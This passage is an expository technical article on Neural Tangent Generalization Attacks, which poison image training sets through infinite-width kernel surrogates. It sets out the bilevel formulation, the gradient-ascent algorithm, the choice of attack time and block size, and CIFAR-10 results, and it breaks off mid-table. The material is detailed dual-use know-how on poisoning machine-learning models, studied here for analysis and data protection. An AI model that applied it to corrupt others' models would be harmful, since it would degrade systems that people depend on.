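# Poisoning unknown neural networks through infinite-width kernel surrogates

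## Poisoning an unknown network, and the kernel description of wide networks

Data poisoning means altering the data used to train a machine-learning model so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoner doesn't need access to the model, so poisoning is a threat to anyone who trains on material gathered from the internet. It could also protect people whose material is gathered without their permission. A healthcare site or a music service could change its files before publishing them, too slightly for a visitor to notice, so that a neural network trained on them learns little of use. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) proposed a method for doing this to image collections. Researchers call the person who poisons the data an "attacker", even when that person owns the data.

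The owner of a published photograph doesn't know which network a stranger will train on it, or with what architecture, starting weights or learning rate. An attacker normally computes a poison against a particular model, but here the model is unknown. Yuan and Wu instead used the neural tangent kernel, a formula that describes how infinitely wide networks learn, and hoped that the poison would also work on real networks.

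### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

A generalization attack is a poisoning attack that lowers the model's accuracy on all clean test data. Security researchers usually call it an availability attack, because it denies legitimate users the use of the system, and they call the poisoned data an unlearnable dataset. A backdoor attack is narrower because it changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger pattern, such as a small patch of pixels. The model then gives an answer that the attacker chose. Both attacks act during training, unlike the better-known adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an already trained model.

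A poison is clean-label if the attacker changes the inputs slightly and leaves the labels unchanged. This is harder than poisoning with altered labels, since labels affect the training loss as much as images do, but an owner who wants customers to keep using the data can hardly mislabel it. A limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the changes keeps them invisible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Yuan and Wu let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

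The attacker optimises the poison against a model called the surrogate. The victim is the network that someone else later trains on the data. A poison transfers if it works on victims that differ from the surrogate. How much transfer an attacker needs depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim, including its weights. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, and in a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither.

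Papers define gray-box and black-box attacks slightly differently. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, call an attack gray-box if the attacker has any partial knowledge of the model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, assume that a black-box attacker also lacks the victim's training data and has to collect a similar set. A data owner has an advantage over such an attacker, having published the training data.

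### One optimisation inside another

Write $X_D, Y_D$ for the training images and labels, $\delta$ for the perturbations, and $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$ for a network with weights $\theta$. The attacker also holds back some clean images $X_V$ with labels $Y_V$, the validation set, to measure the damage. A clean-label generalization attack is then the problem

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(X_V;\theta^*),\,Y_V\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta} L\big(f(X_D+\delta;\theta),\,Y_D\big).$$

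The minimisation is the victim's ordinary training run, which finds the weights that best fit the poisoned images. The attacker performs the maximisation by choosing the perturbations that make those weights do worst on clean images. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside the other.

The natural way to attack it is gradient ascent: work out how the validation loss would change if each training pixel changed a little, and nudge the pixels accordingly. But a training pixel touches the validation loss only by way of the finished weights. By the chain rule,

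$$\nabla_\delta L_V=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta L_V ,$$

and the first factor is the trouble. It records how the weights at the end of training would have come out if one pixel of one image had been different at the start. Every update of the weights depends on that pixel, both directly and through all the updates before it, so an exact answer means differentiating through the whole run, with higher-order derivatives along the way. Yuan and Wu judged in 2021 that this easily becomes intractable.

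For convex models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, $\partial\theta^*/\partial\delta$ can be computed without the history of training. Every local minimum of their training loss is a global minimum, and the gradient there is zero. Differentiating this zero-gradient condition gives a linear equation for $\partial\theta^*/\partial\delta$, but the equation involves a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), inverting this matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights and memory proportional to the square. The paper's small digit-recognition network had more than 450,000 weights, so the matrix would have some 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid storing the matrix, but they still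 require the gradient to be zero to good numerical precision, and people usually stop training a deep network well before that. A deep network's loss also has many points where the gradient is zero, and the condition does not determine which of them the victim will reach.

Muñoz-González and colleagues showed that it was possible to differentiate through training. They cut the run short and then retraced its steps backwards, recomputing the weights along the way to avoid storing them. Yuan and Wu list this among methods that treat the final weights as known and fixed, but that description doesn't fit, because the weights are recomputed as the poison changes. Against a deep network, the method was only a proof of concept with 10 poison images, computed one at a time, whereas a data owner wants to perturb tens of thousands.

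Yuan and Wu describe two other attacks, both from 2019, that solve only part of the problem, and later compare their own attack with them. Chan-Hon-Tong's Return Favor Attack chooses a set of bad weights beforehand and fits the perturbations to them, so the weights no longer respond to the poison. DeepConfuse, by Feng and colleagues, alternates between training a network that generates perturbations and training a classifier, and has trouble converging.

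### The poor record of convex surrogates

If convex models are easy to poison, an attacker could poison one and hope the attack transfers to a deep network. Yuan and Wu dismiss this idea in one sentence, citing Muñoz-González and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues as having shown that attacks built on convex models don't transfer to deep networks. Both papers report discouraging results, but the evidence is weaker than Yuan and Wu suggest.

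Muñoz-González and colleagues put 10 poison images into a training set of 1,000 handwritten digits. Poisons computed on logistic regression raised that model's own error rate from 2% to 4.3% but had no effect on a convolutional network (the standard design for images, which slides small filters across the picture). Poisons computed on the convolutional network itself barely hurt it either, so the experiment doesn't show whether logistic regression was a bad surrogate or 10 images were too few to harm the network. Poisons transferred better in the same paper's spam and ransomware detection experiments, which added up to 20 poison points to 100 training examples. There, poisons made on linear classifiers noticeably damaged a small network with ten hidden neurons, though less than they damaged other linear classifiers.

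Demontis and colleagues tested poison shares of up to 20% on the task of telling handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 clean training images. They did not compute poisons on neural networks, and called the efficient design of such attacks an open problem. Neural networks were quite robust to poisons computed on strongly regularised linear surrogates (models held to simple, smooth solutions). They suggested that a big network has enough capacity to fit a few odd points without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

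That reason probably matters less when every image in the collection carries a perturbation, since there are no odd points to set apart. Both groups added a limited number of points, often visibly strange ones, to otherwise clean data. Their results support the claim that a few poisons made on simple linear models do little to large networks, but they do not show that convexity itself rules out transfer. This matters because the kernel surrogate is also convex.

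Demontis and colleagues also worked out what makes a good surrogate. When the perturbation is small enough for the victim's loss to be roughly linear in it, the ratio of a transferred attack's damage to a white-box attack's damage is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the victim's loss gradients with respect to the attacked input. They called this gradient alignment. Transfer also depends on how stable the surrogate's loss is, because a jagged loss leads the attacker to a local maximum that other models do not share. In their poisoning experiments, alignment mattered more than stability, and the best surrogates were mostly those regularised about as strongly as the victim.

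So an attacker would like a model that has a closed-form solution, as convex models do, and that responds to changes in its training data the way deep networks do.

### The neural tangent kernel

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel, and *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) worked out its consequences in the form that the attack uses.

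Take a network with a single number as output and starting weights $\theta_0$. As long as the weights stay close to where they began, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but still a complicated function of the image $x$. It is a linear regression model in which the features of an image are the network's gradients, one for each weight.

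Now train by gradient descent in very small steps at learning rate $\eta$, on the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Each training image pulls the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its current error. The prediction on any image $x$, whether or not it belongs to the training set, then changes as

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

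The function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a similarity score for pairs of images. Two images score high if changing the weights to raise the output on one also raises it on the other, so an error on a training image mostly affects the outputs on images that the network treats as similar to it.

So far, the only approximation in this equation for the prediction is the assumption of small steps. The equation holds for any network whose gradients exist, provided one recomputes $k$ from the current weights at every moment. An attacker cannot do this because they do not know the victim's weights at any point in training.

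### Why the kernel stands still in wide networks

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons shows the reason. Let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

with random starting weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ and a nonlinearity $\phi$. Working out the gradients gives

$$k(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big[\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x')+a_j^2\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big].$$

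The kernel is an average over neurons. With many independent random neurons, this average is close to its expected value, so two very wide networks of the same design start with nearly the same kernel even though their random initial weights differ.

The kernel also barely changes during training. Every gradient carries a factor $1/\sqrt m$, so each weight moves by an amount of that order. Each neuron then shifts the output by about $1/m$, and $m$ such shifts in the same direction add up to an amount that does not shrink with width. The output can therefore go from noise to the right answer without any single neuron changing appreciably. The kernel stays nearly fixed because it is an average of terms that each hardly change.

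Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers widen, the kernel converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays at that limit during training. Lee and colleagues bounded the gap between a network's output and that of its linear expansion. For squared loss and a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel, the gap at every point in training shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This result assumes a fixed dataset as the width goes to infinity, and in their experiments the gap grew with the size of the dataset.

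### From training to kernel regression

Once $k$ is constant, the equation for the predictions is a linear differential equation, and it can be solved on paper. Let $K$ be the table of kernel scores between all pairs of training images, $k(x,X)$ the row of scores between a new image $x$ and the training images, and $Y$ the labels. Averaged over random starting weights, the prediction after training time $t$ is

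$$\bar f_t(x)=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K t}\big)\,Y .$$

As the training time $t$ goes to infinity, the exponential disappears and the prediction becomes $k(x,X)K^{-1}Y$. This is kernel regression, a method much older than the NTK, which predicts with a sum of the training labels weighted using the similarities. At finite $t$, the formula describes a partly trained network. The network first learns the patterns in the labels that match the largest eigenvalues of $K$ and may take far longer to learn the others, which is one argument for stopping early.

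The formula contains no network weights. It replaces the victim's training run, the inner half of the bilevel problem, with an explicit function of the training images, which an attacker can differentiate. Yuan and Wu's attack, usually called NTGA, does this. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same simplification in terms of optimisation. Kernel gradient flow, which is a convex problem, approximates training well for a wide enough network. The attacker therefore has a convex surrogate again, but this one is derived from neural networks.

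Even at infinite width, the formula gives only the average over random initialisations, and individual networks vary around it. The formula also requires squared loss, which treats class labels as numbers to be matched. Most image classifiers instead minimise cross-entropy, a loss on predicted probabilities, which has no such formula, only a differential equation that must be solved numerically.

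### Which kernel, and which kind of training

NTK refers to two different kernels. The infinite-width kernel is the fixed limit that a given architecture approaches as its layers grow wider. Deriving one by hand used to take weeks or months, according to *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), whose software library translates an architecture layer by layer into the matching kernel computation. Yuan and Wu built their attack with this library. The empirical kernel is computed from the actual weights of one finite network, either at initialisation or after training. It depends on that network's random initialisation and, if computed after training, on whatever the network has learned. An attacker who uses the infinite-width kernel relies on guessing the architecture correctly, or on architecture not mattering much. An empirical kernel ties the poison more closely to one particular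 network.

Training is called lazy when the weights move so little that the kernel stays nearly constant. The term comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which showed that lazy training results from the scale of the model's output rather than from width itself. For almost any model whose output starts at zero, multiplying the output by a large factor $\alpha$ means that the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to fit the data, and the model then behaves like its linear expansion however narrow it is. Conversely, an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer network need not be lazy if its sum is divided by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$. Infinitely wide networks are therefore kernel machines under a particular, commonly used scaling, but not necessarily under others.

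The alternative is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations, and with them its kernel, change with the data. In a small example, Chizat and colleagues generated data from a network with three hidden neurons and trained a larger network on it. Under ordinary training, the larger network's neurons turned towards the three true directions. Under lazy training, the network fitted the data with only a slight shift of its weights, but its neurons did not turn towards those directions and it predicted worse on new inputs. Convolutional image classifiers also lost accuracy when trained in the lazy regime, and Chizat and colleagues thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on hard tasks. Lee and colleagues knew of this argument but were more hopeful, because in their experiments a wide residual network (a deep design with shortcut connections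 between layers) followed its linear expansion closely on CIFAR-10.

The disagreement matters for poisoning because the victim networks a data owner worries about are finite and may well learn features. To find out whether a poison made for the kernel works on them at all, researchers can train real networks on the poisoned data and measure their accuracy on clean images.

Even if the poison works on unknown networks, that would not be enough to show that the kernel describes them well. The kernel's loss might simply be smooth, so that gradient ascent on it finds perturbations that would hurt most learners, or the perturbations might contain some easy pattern that any model learns first. If the poison does depend on the kernel being an accurate description, it should weaken as the victims move away from lazy training. Otherwise, it could still work outside that regime, and a cruder surrogate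 might have worked as well.

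## How a kernel formula replaces training in the attack

In NTGA, Yuan and Wu replace the victim's training run with the closed-form prediction for infinitely wide networks, so the attacker computes the poison without training a network.

### The surrogate's prediction

Write $K_{nn}$ for the table of kernel scores between the $n$ training images, $K_{mn}$ for the scores between the $m$ validation images and the training images, and $f_n$ and $f_m$ for the predictions on the two sets. On the training images, with labels $Y$, the equation for the predictions becomes

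$$\frac{df_n}{dt}=-\eta K_{nn}\,(f_n-Y).$$

The errors $r=Y-f_n$ therefore satisfy $dr/dt=-\eta K_{nn}r$, which is exponential decay with a matrix in place of a number. Averaged over random starting weights, the output of a wide network begins at zero. The average error thus begins at $Y$ and has shrunk to $e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\,Y$ by time $t$. The validation images take no part in training, but their predictions move with the errors on the training images:

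$$\frac{df_m}{dt}=\eta K_{mn}\,r=\eta K_{mn}\,e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\,Y.$$

Integrating from 0 to $t$ gives the closed form again, now for all the validation images at once:

$$f_m(t)=K_{mn}\,K_{nn}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\big)\,Y.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The factor $I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}$ turns the labels into the values the network has fitted by time $t$. The inverse $K_{nn}^{-1}$ converts these into one weight per training image and corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical images with the same label share the weight that one of them would get alone. For each validation image, $K_{mn}$ then multiplies each weight by the validation image's similarity to the corresponding training image and sums the results. With ten classes, $Y$ has ten columns, and the formula treats each column separately.

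The inverse has to exist, and Jacot and colleagues proved that it does for distinct images scaled to the same length, as long as the network has a hidden layer and its nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

NTGA attacks only this mean. For a single wide network, Lee and colleagues add a second term. This term is what remains of the network's random initial output after training, and it does not vanish on new images.

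### An example with two training images

Take one training image labelled +1 and another labelled −1. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, and their similarity to each other is 0.6. A validation image of class +1 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to them. After full training the exponential is gone, and the prediction is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{0.8-0.5}{1-0.6}=\frac{0.3}{0.4}=0.75.$$

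The sign gives the class, so the prediction is right. The attacker then perturbs the two training images so that the validation image's similarities to them become 0.6 and 0.7, while their similarity to each other stays at 0.6. The prediction becomes $-0.1/0.4=-0.25$, which has the wrong sign. The surrogate still fits both training labels exactly, and the attacker has changed neither the labels nor the validation image.

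The denominator also affects the prediction. If the two training images had a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the same gap of −0.1 would give a prediction of −1. When nearly identical images have opposite labels, the fitted function has to be steep, so small changes in similarity cause large changes in prediction.

### Gradient ascent on the perturbations

With the formula in place of training, the bilevel problem becomes an ordinary maximisation:

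$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\Big(\hat K_{mn}\hat K_{nn}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\hat K_{nn}t}\big)Y_D,\;Y_V\Big).$$

The hats mean that the attacker computes the kernel scores from the perturbed training images $X_D+\delta$. The validation images stay clean.

Changing a pixel of a training image now changes some kernel scores, which change the predictions, which change the validation loss. Software can differentiate each step. In the two-image example, let $a$ and $b$ be the validation image's similarities to the first and second training images, and let $c$ be the similarity between the two training images. The prediction is $(a-b)/(1-c)$, and its derivatives with respect to $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2.5, −2.5 and about 1.9. To lower the prediction, the attacker uses these derivatives to change the training images so that the first is less similar to the validation image, the second is more similar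 to it, and the two are less similar to each other.

The algorithm is projected gradient ascent on the training images, with their labels left unchanged. It starts from some perturbation within the size limit and computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to every training pixel. It then moves each pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, using only the gradient's sign to choose the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel value is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, the projection brings it back to the limit. The algorithm then recomputes the kernel scores and repeats.

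Yuan and Wu ran ten such steps. On CIFAR-10, each step was 0.003 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so ten steps in the same direction total 0.030, just under the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

### Attack time as a filter

The remaining choice is $t$, the training time at which the attacker evaluates the surrogate. To see what it does, split the labels along the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $K_{nn}$, which are patterns of values across the training set. If $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of $u_i$, the prediction on an image $x$ is

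$$f_t(x)=\sum_i c_i(x)\,\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big),\qquad c_i(x)=\frac{\big(k(x,X)\,u_i\big)\big(u_i^{\top}Y\big)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each pattern eventually contributes a fixed amount $c_i(x)$, but the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. When the training time $t$ is small, it has learned only the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

In the example with two images the filter has no effect on the class. The labels +1 and −1 lie along a single eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.4, so the poisoned prediction is $-0.25(1-e^{-0.4\eta t})$, which is wrong from the first moment and stays wrong. More patterns allow the sign to change. Write $s=\eta t$ and suppose that a validation image of class +1 has the score

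$$-0.4\,\big(1-e^{-10s}\big)+1.0\,\big(1-e^{-0.1s}\big).$$

The poison makes a strong pattern, with eigenvalue 10, count against the right answer, while a weak pattern, with eigenvalue 0.1, still supports it. At $s=1$ the network has learned all of the strong pattern and a tenth of the weak one, so the score is −0.305 and the network gets the answer wrong. At $s=10$ the score is +0.232 and the answer is right. The sign changes near $s=5.1$, so the poison works if the victim's owner stops training before then and fails if training continues past it. If the strong pattern supported the right answer and the weak one opposed it, the poison would fail early in training and work later.

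Real data can have this kind of spread. Jacot and colleagues took 512 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and computed the three largest eigenvalues with the kernel of a network 10,000 neurons wide. The first was about 42 times the second, so the second pattern takes about 42 times as long to learn. Most of that gap is uninformative, because the first pattern has nearly the same value for every image.

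Practitioners usually stop training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, so an attack aimed at the end of training may come too late. On the fully connected surrogate, Yuan and Wu found that the poison computed for $t=\infty$ did the most damage only after about a million steps, long after early stopping would have ended training. A very small $t$ aims the attack too early, because the surrogate then describes a network that has hardly begun to learn. They also tested the poisons on other infinite-width kernels. Poisons made with a small $t$ worked better on kernels evaluated early, and poisons made with a large $t$ worked better on kernels evaluated late, as expected from the filter.

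Yuan and Wu suggest using the surrogate's learning curves to choose $t$, since its early-stopping points closely matched those of a real fully connected network. This helps an attacker who knows roughly what kind of network the victim is. For the "best" poisoned datasets they released, they chose $t$ from experimental results, and the CIFAR-10 values were 4,096 for the fully connected surrogate and 8 for the convolutional one. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim would have to train some trial networks to choose between such values in a principled way.

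### Joint perturbations, and why they come in blocks

The attacker solves for all the perturbations together, because the right change to one image depends on the others. In the two-image example, the derivative of the prediction with respect to $c$ is $(a-b)/(1-c)^2$, so making the training images more alike helps the victim while the prediction is right but makes the error worse once $b$ exceeds $a$. Yuan and Wu call such perturbations collaborative. In the earlier Return Favor Attack, the perturbation of an image depends only on that image and on weights fixed beforehand.

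Attacking the whole training set at once takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to invert $K_{nn}$, take its exponential, and differentiate through both. For 40,000 training images, $K_{nn}$ has 1.6 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows roughly with the cube of the number of images. Yuan and Wu therefore split the training set into blocks and ran the attack on each block separately, ignoring the images in the others. Ten blocks of 4,000 need a tenth of the entries and about a hundredth of the inversion time. Different machines can also handle different blocks.

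The victim, however, trains on all the blocks together, so each block's poison is optimised against a learner fitted to 4,000 images but used against one fitted to 40,000. This can only work if the perturbations computed separately for each block reinforce each other, or at least do not cancel out.

Larger blocks did more harm in every comparison. With the fully connected surrogate on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a common residual network, reached 89.8% test accuracy when blocks held a single image, compared with 91.9% when it was trained on clean data. Its accuracy fell to 80.3% with blocks of 100, 49.6% with blocks of 1,000 and 39.7% with blocks of 4,000. Yuan and Wu conclude that collaboration is a key to the attack's success.

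That is probably right for this experiment, but the formula suggests that it depends on $t$. When $t$ is very small, $K_{nn}^{-1}(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t})$ is close to $\eta t I$, and the prediction reduces to

$$f_t(x)\approx\eta t\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i .$$

The inverse no longer appears, so each training image adds its own term. To a first approximation, an image's best perturbation no longer depends on the other images, so splitting the data into blocks should barely affect the attack. The accuracies for blocks of 4,000 match those Yuan and Wu report for $t=4{,}096$, a late attack, where the interaction between images should be strong. Yuan and Wu do not give the same comparison for a small $t$.

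Even with blocks, NTGA took Yuan and Wu about 5 hours to poison CIFAR-10. That was faster than DeepConfuse, which took 5 to 7 days, but slow compared with NTGA's successors. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a later measurement of 5.2 hours for NTGA and about half an hour for error-maximising noise, which computes ordinary adversarial examples against one trained network and uses them as training data.

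### What the formula assumes

The prediction is exact only if the victim trains with squared loss, uses the whole dataset at every update, and takes very small steps. Few real victims meet these conditions. For finite steps, Lee and colleagues replace the exponential with repeated multiplication by $I-\eta K_{nn}$. Each step then multiplies the component along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. This approximates exponential decay when $\eta\lambda_i$ is small, but the component grows without limit when $\eta\lambda_i$ exceeds 2.

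Yuan and Wu trained their ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, batches of 128, momentum, an initial learning rate of 0.1, and random image flips and crops. The flips and crops would break the formula even for an infinitely wide network, because the victim trains on a slightly different set in each pass, while the attacker computed $K_{nn}$ for one fixed set.

The formula also assumes infinite width and a particular architecture, which the attacker has to choose before computing the kernel. Yuan and Wu used two architectures. One has five fully connected layers with a smooth, S-shaped nonlinearity. The other has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and omits pooling (averaging over neighbouring positions) because computing the kernel with pooling would take too much computation.

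The mean prediction can also differ from the predictions of individual networks. Suppose the mean on a validation image of class +1 is −0.25, as in the first example, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across networks. About one network in six would then classify the image correctly. The poisoned images also affect the size of this variation, which the attack's objective ignores.

Yuan and Wu found that the surrogate's learning curves stayed close to those of a real fully connected network on both clean and poisoned data. But the attack isn't guaranteed to work when the formula's assumptions don't hold. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022), which also uses a kernel formula in place of training to design backdoors, warns that the resulting poisons might not work when actual networks are trained on them.

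### The argument from universal approximation

Yuan and Wu argue that the surrogate can represent victim networks with any weights and any architecture, so it does not have to match the victim's design closely. This claim goes beyond what the formula guarantees. Five years later, Hapuarachchi and Xiong still credit the kernel approximation for the attack's success on unknown networks.

The claim about weights is reasonable, since a poison that shifts the mean far enough should harm most networks of that design. But infinitely many initialisations still cover only one architecture, so Yuan and Wu appeal to the universal approximation theorem to extend the claim to others. According to this theorem, a wide enough network with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired.

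The theorem covers which functions a network can represent, but a poison's effect depends on which function training reaches from a given dataset. The two-image example shows the difference. Suppose one architecture's kernel gives the validation image similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the unperturbed training images, and another's gives 0.6 and 0.7. Both fit the training labels exactly, but the first predicts 0.75 for the validation image and the second predicts −0.25.

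Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that such differences can be large. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network by setting some connections to zero and making others equal. But on one simple task, convolutional networks need only a fixed number of examples, however large the input, while fully connected networks trained by standard gradient methods need a number that grows with the square of the input's dimension, regardless of their width or depth. The proof relies on the fact that rotating all training and test inputs in the same way does not change the predictions of a fully connected network trained from Gaussian starting weights.

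The fully connected surrogate has this symmetry too. Its kernel depends only on the lengths of two images and their inner product, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same order leaves every entry of $K_{nn}$ and $K_{mn}$ unchanged. The surrogate therefore makes no use of which pixels are neighbours, whereas a convolutional victim is built around that information. Yuan and Wu rely on the same difference when they suggest that small values of $t$ work better against convolutional victims because those networks learn more efficiently from images.

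The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect transfer between architectures. Yet the best NTGA poison cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 33%, so something other than the theorem must explain the transfer.

Yuan and Wu made poisons with one fully connected kernel, five layers deep, and tested them on 1,200 other kernels with different depths and starting variances. The poisons worked well across most of that range. The result supports a narrower claim, though, because all of these victims were infinitely wide and fully connected, and the test used only 512 training images to save computation.

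### The argument from smoothness

The second argument is more promising because experiments can test it. Demontis and colleagues had already argued that a smooth surrogate loss helps attacks transfer, and had credited the smoothness to simpler, more strongly regularised models. Yuan and Wu propose that widening a network also makes its loss change more smoothly as the training data change.

As evidence, Yuan and Wu computed the 100 largest eigenvalues of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the poisoned images, which measure the loss's curvature. They tested fully connected networks with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer and convolutional networks with 16 to 512 channels. The eigenvalues became more even as the networks grew wider, and they inferred that infinite width would be best. This is an extrapolation from finite networks, and evenness is an indirect measure, since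 large curvature can mislead gradient ascent even when it is even. It is also unclear from their description which loss they differentiated. The attack depends on the validation loss after retraining on the poisoned images. The training loss at fixed weights is far easier to differentiate but much less informative about a poison.

They offer a second sign of smoothness. When they replaced the ten small steps with a single step of the maximum size, the attack seemed to lose little strength, as one would expect if the gradient hardly changes between steps. Their results only partly support this. With the fully connected surrogate and a victim of matching design, the poison for $t=8$ on CIFAR-10 gave about 35% accuracy either way. On MNIST at $t=512$, ten steps brought accuracy down to 1.2%, but one step brought it down only to 44%. The size limit on MNIST is about ten times looser, so a single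 step there is much larger. The formula suggests that $t$ matters too, because the inverse $K_{nn}^{-1}$, which makes the prediction sensitive to small changes, has little influence early in training and much more later. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from targeting an early point in training, regardless of the network's width.

Results on test-time attacks do not necessarily contradict the claim about width, because they concern a different kind of sensitivity. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) derived a local bound on how fast a network's output changes with its input, and found that the bound grows with the square root of the width. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) likewise found that wider and deeper networks have a larger upper bound of this kind. Both results hold the weights fixed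 and vary the test image, whereas NTGA varies the training images and lets the weights respond. A network could therefore be sensitive to changes in a test image but respond smoothly to changes in its training images.

Attacks made on a smoother surrogate can transfer less well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied test-time attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates, meaning surrogates trained on images perturbed to fool them. As the training perturbations grew, the surrogates became steadily smoother but their gradients became less like the victims', and the attacks transferred better at first and then worse. If poisoning behaves similarly, infinite width helps only while the kernel's gradients point in roughly the same direction as the victim's. In the poisoning experiments of Demontis and colleagues, this alignment mattered more than stability.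 Yuan and Wu did not measure alignment, and they did not test their claim directly by comparing how well poisons made on surrogates of increasing width transferred.

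## Networks trained on kernel-made poisons: the 2021 experiments

Yuan and Wu tested whether poisons computed on a kernel harm the networks people train, a question that neither universal approximation nor smoothness settles. They trained finite networks on poisoned image datasets and measured their accuracy on clean test images. The poisons greatly reduced this accuracy, even for networks very different from the surrogate. The reason is much harder to determine from these experiments.

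### Data, limits and victims

Yuan and Wu used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, and a set of 2,600 photographs from two ImageNet classes, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they limited perturbations to 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet. In most tests they poisoned every training image, assuming that the attacker owns the data. They averaged each result over five runs.

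The 2021 experiments tested poisons made with the two infinite-width surrogates, one fully connected and one convolutional, on five kinds of victim network. Two victims had the same layers as the surrogates but finite width, with 512 neurons per hidden layer in the fully connected network and 64 channels per convolutional layer in the convolutional one. Both minimised squared loss, the loss assumed in the kernel formula. The third victim was a fully connected network that used ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, instead of the S-shaped one. The last two were ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the latter a very deep convolutional network whose layers also receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The last three victims minimised cross-entropy. A test was gray-box if the poison was made with the surrogate that matched the victim, and black-box otherwise.

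Yuan and Wu's paper and its supplement differ on the size of the attacker's validation set and on the ImageNet block size. The paper gives the validation set as 15% of each training set, while the supplement gives 10,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 190 for ImageNet. The supplement's figures are more plausible for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because they leave exactly ten blocks of the sizes given in both documents, 5,000 images for MNIST and 4,000 for CIFAR-10. This section uses the supplement's CIFAR-10 split of 40,000 training and 10,000 validation images. For ImageNet, the paper gives blocks of 1,000 images and the supplement blocks of 2,220. Removing 190 images from each of the two classes would leave exactly 2,220, so the ImageNet attack may have used a single block.

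### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 10. The kernel columns show results for NTGA poisons made with the convolutional (conv.) or fully connected (f.c.) surrogate at attack time $t$. The table also includes DeepConfuse for comparison. Feng, Cai and Zhou introduced this method in *Learning to Confuse*, and it uses a finite convolutional network as its surrogate.

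| Victim | Clean | DeepConfuse | Conv., t = 8 | Conv., t = 4,096 | Conv., t = ∞ | F.c., t = 64 | F.c., t = 4,096 | F.c., t = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 49.57 | 32.59 | 28.81 | 25.20 | 33.50 | 32.57 | 20.63 | 43.61 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 54.55 | 35.06 | 32.11 | 30.06 | 38.47 | 36.42 | 25.95 | 46.80 |
| Small convolutional | 78.12 | 44.84 | 40.52 | 48.19 | 65.59 | 44.84 | 36.05 | 77.43 |
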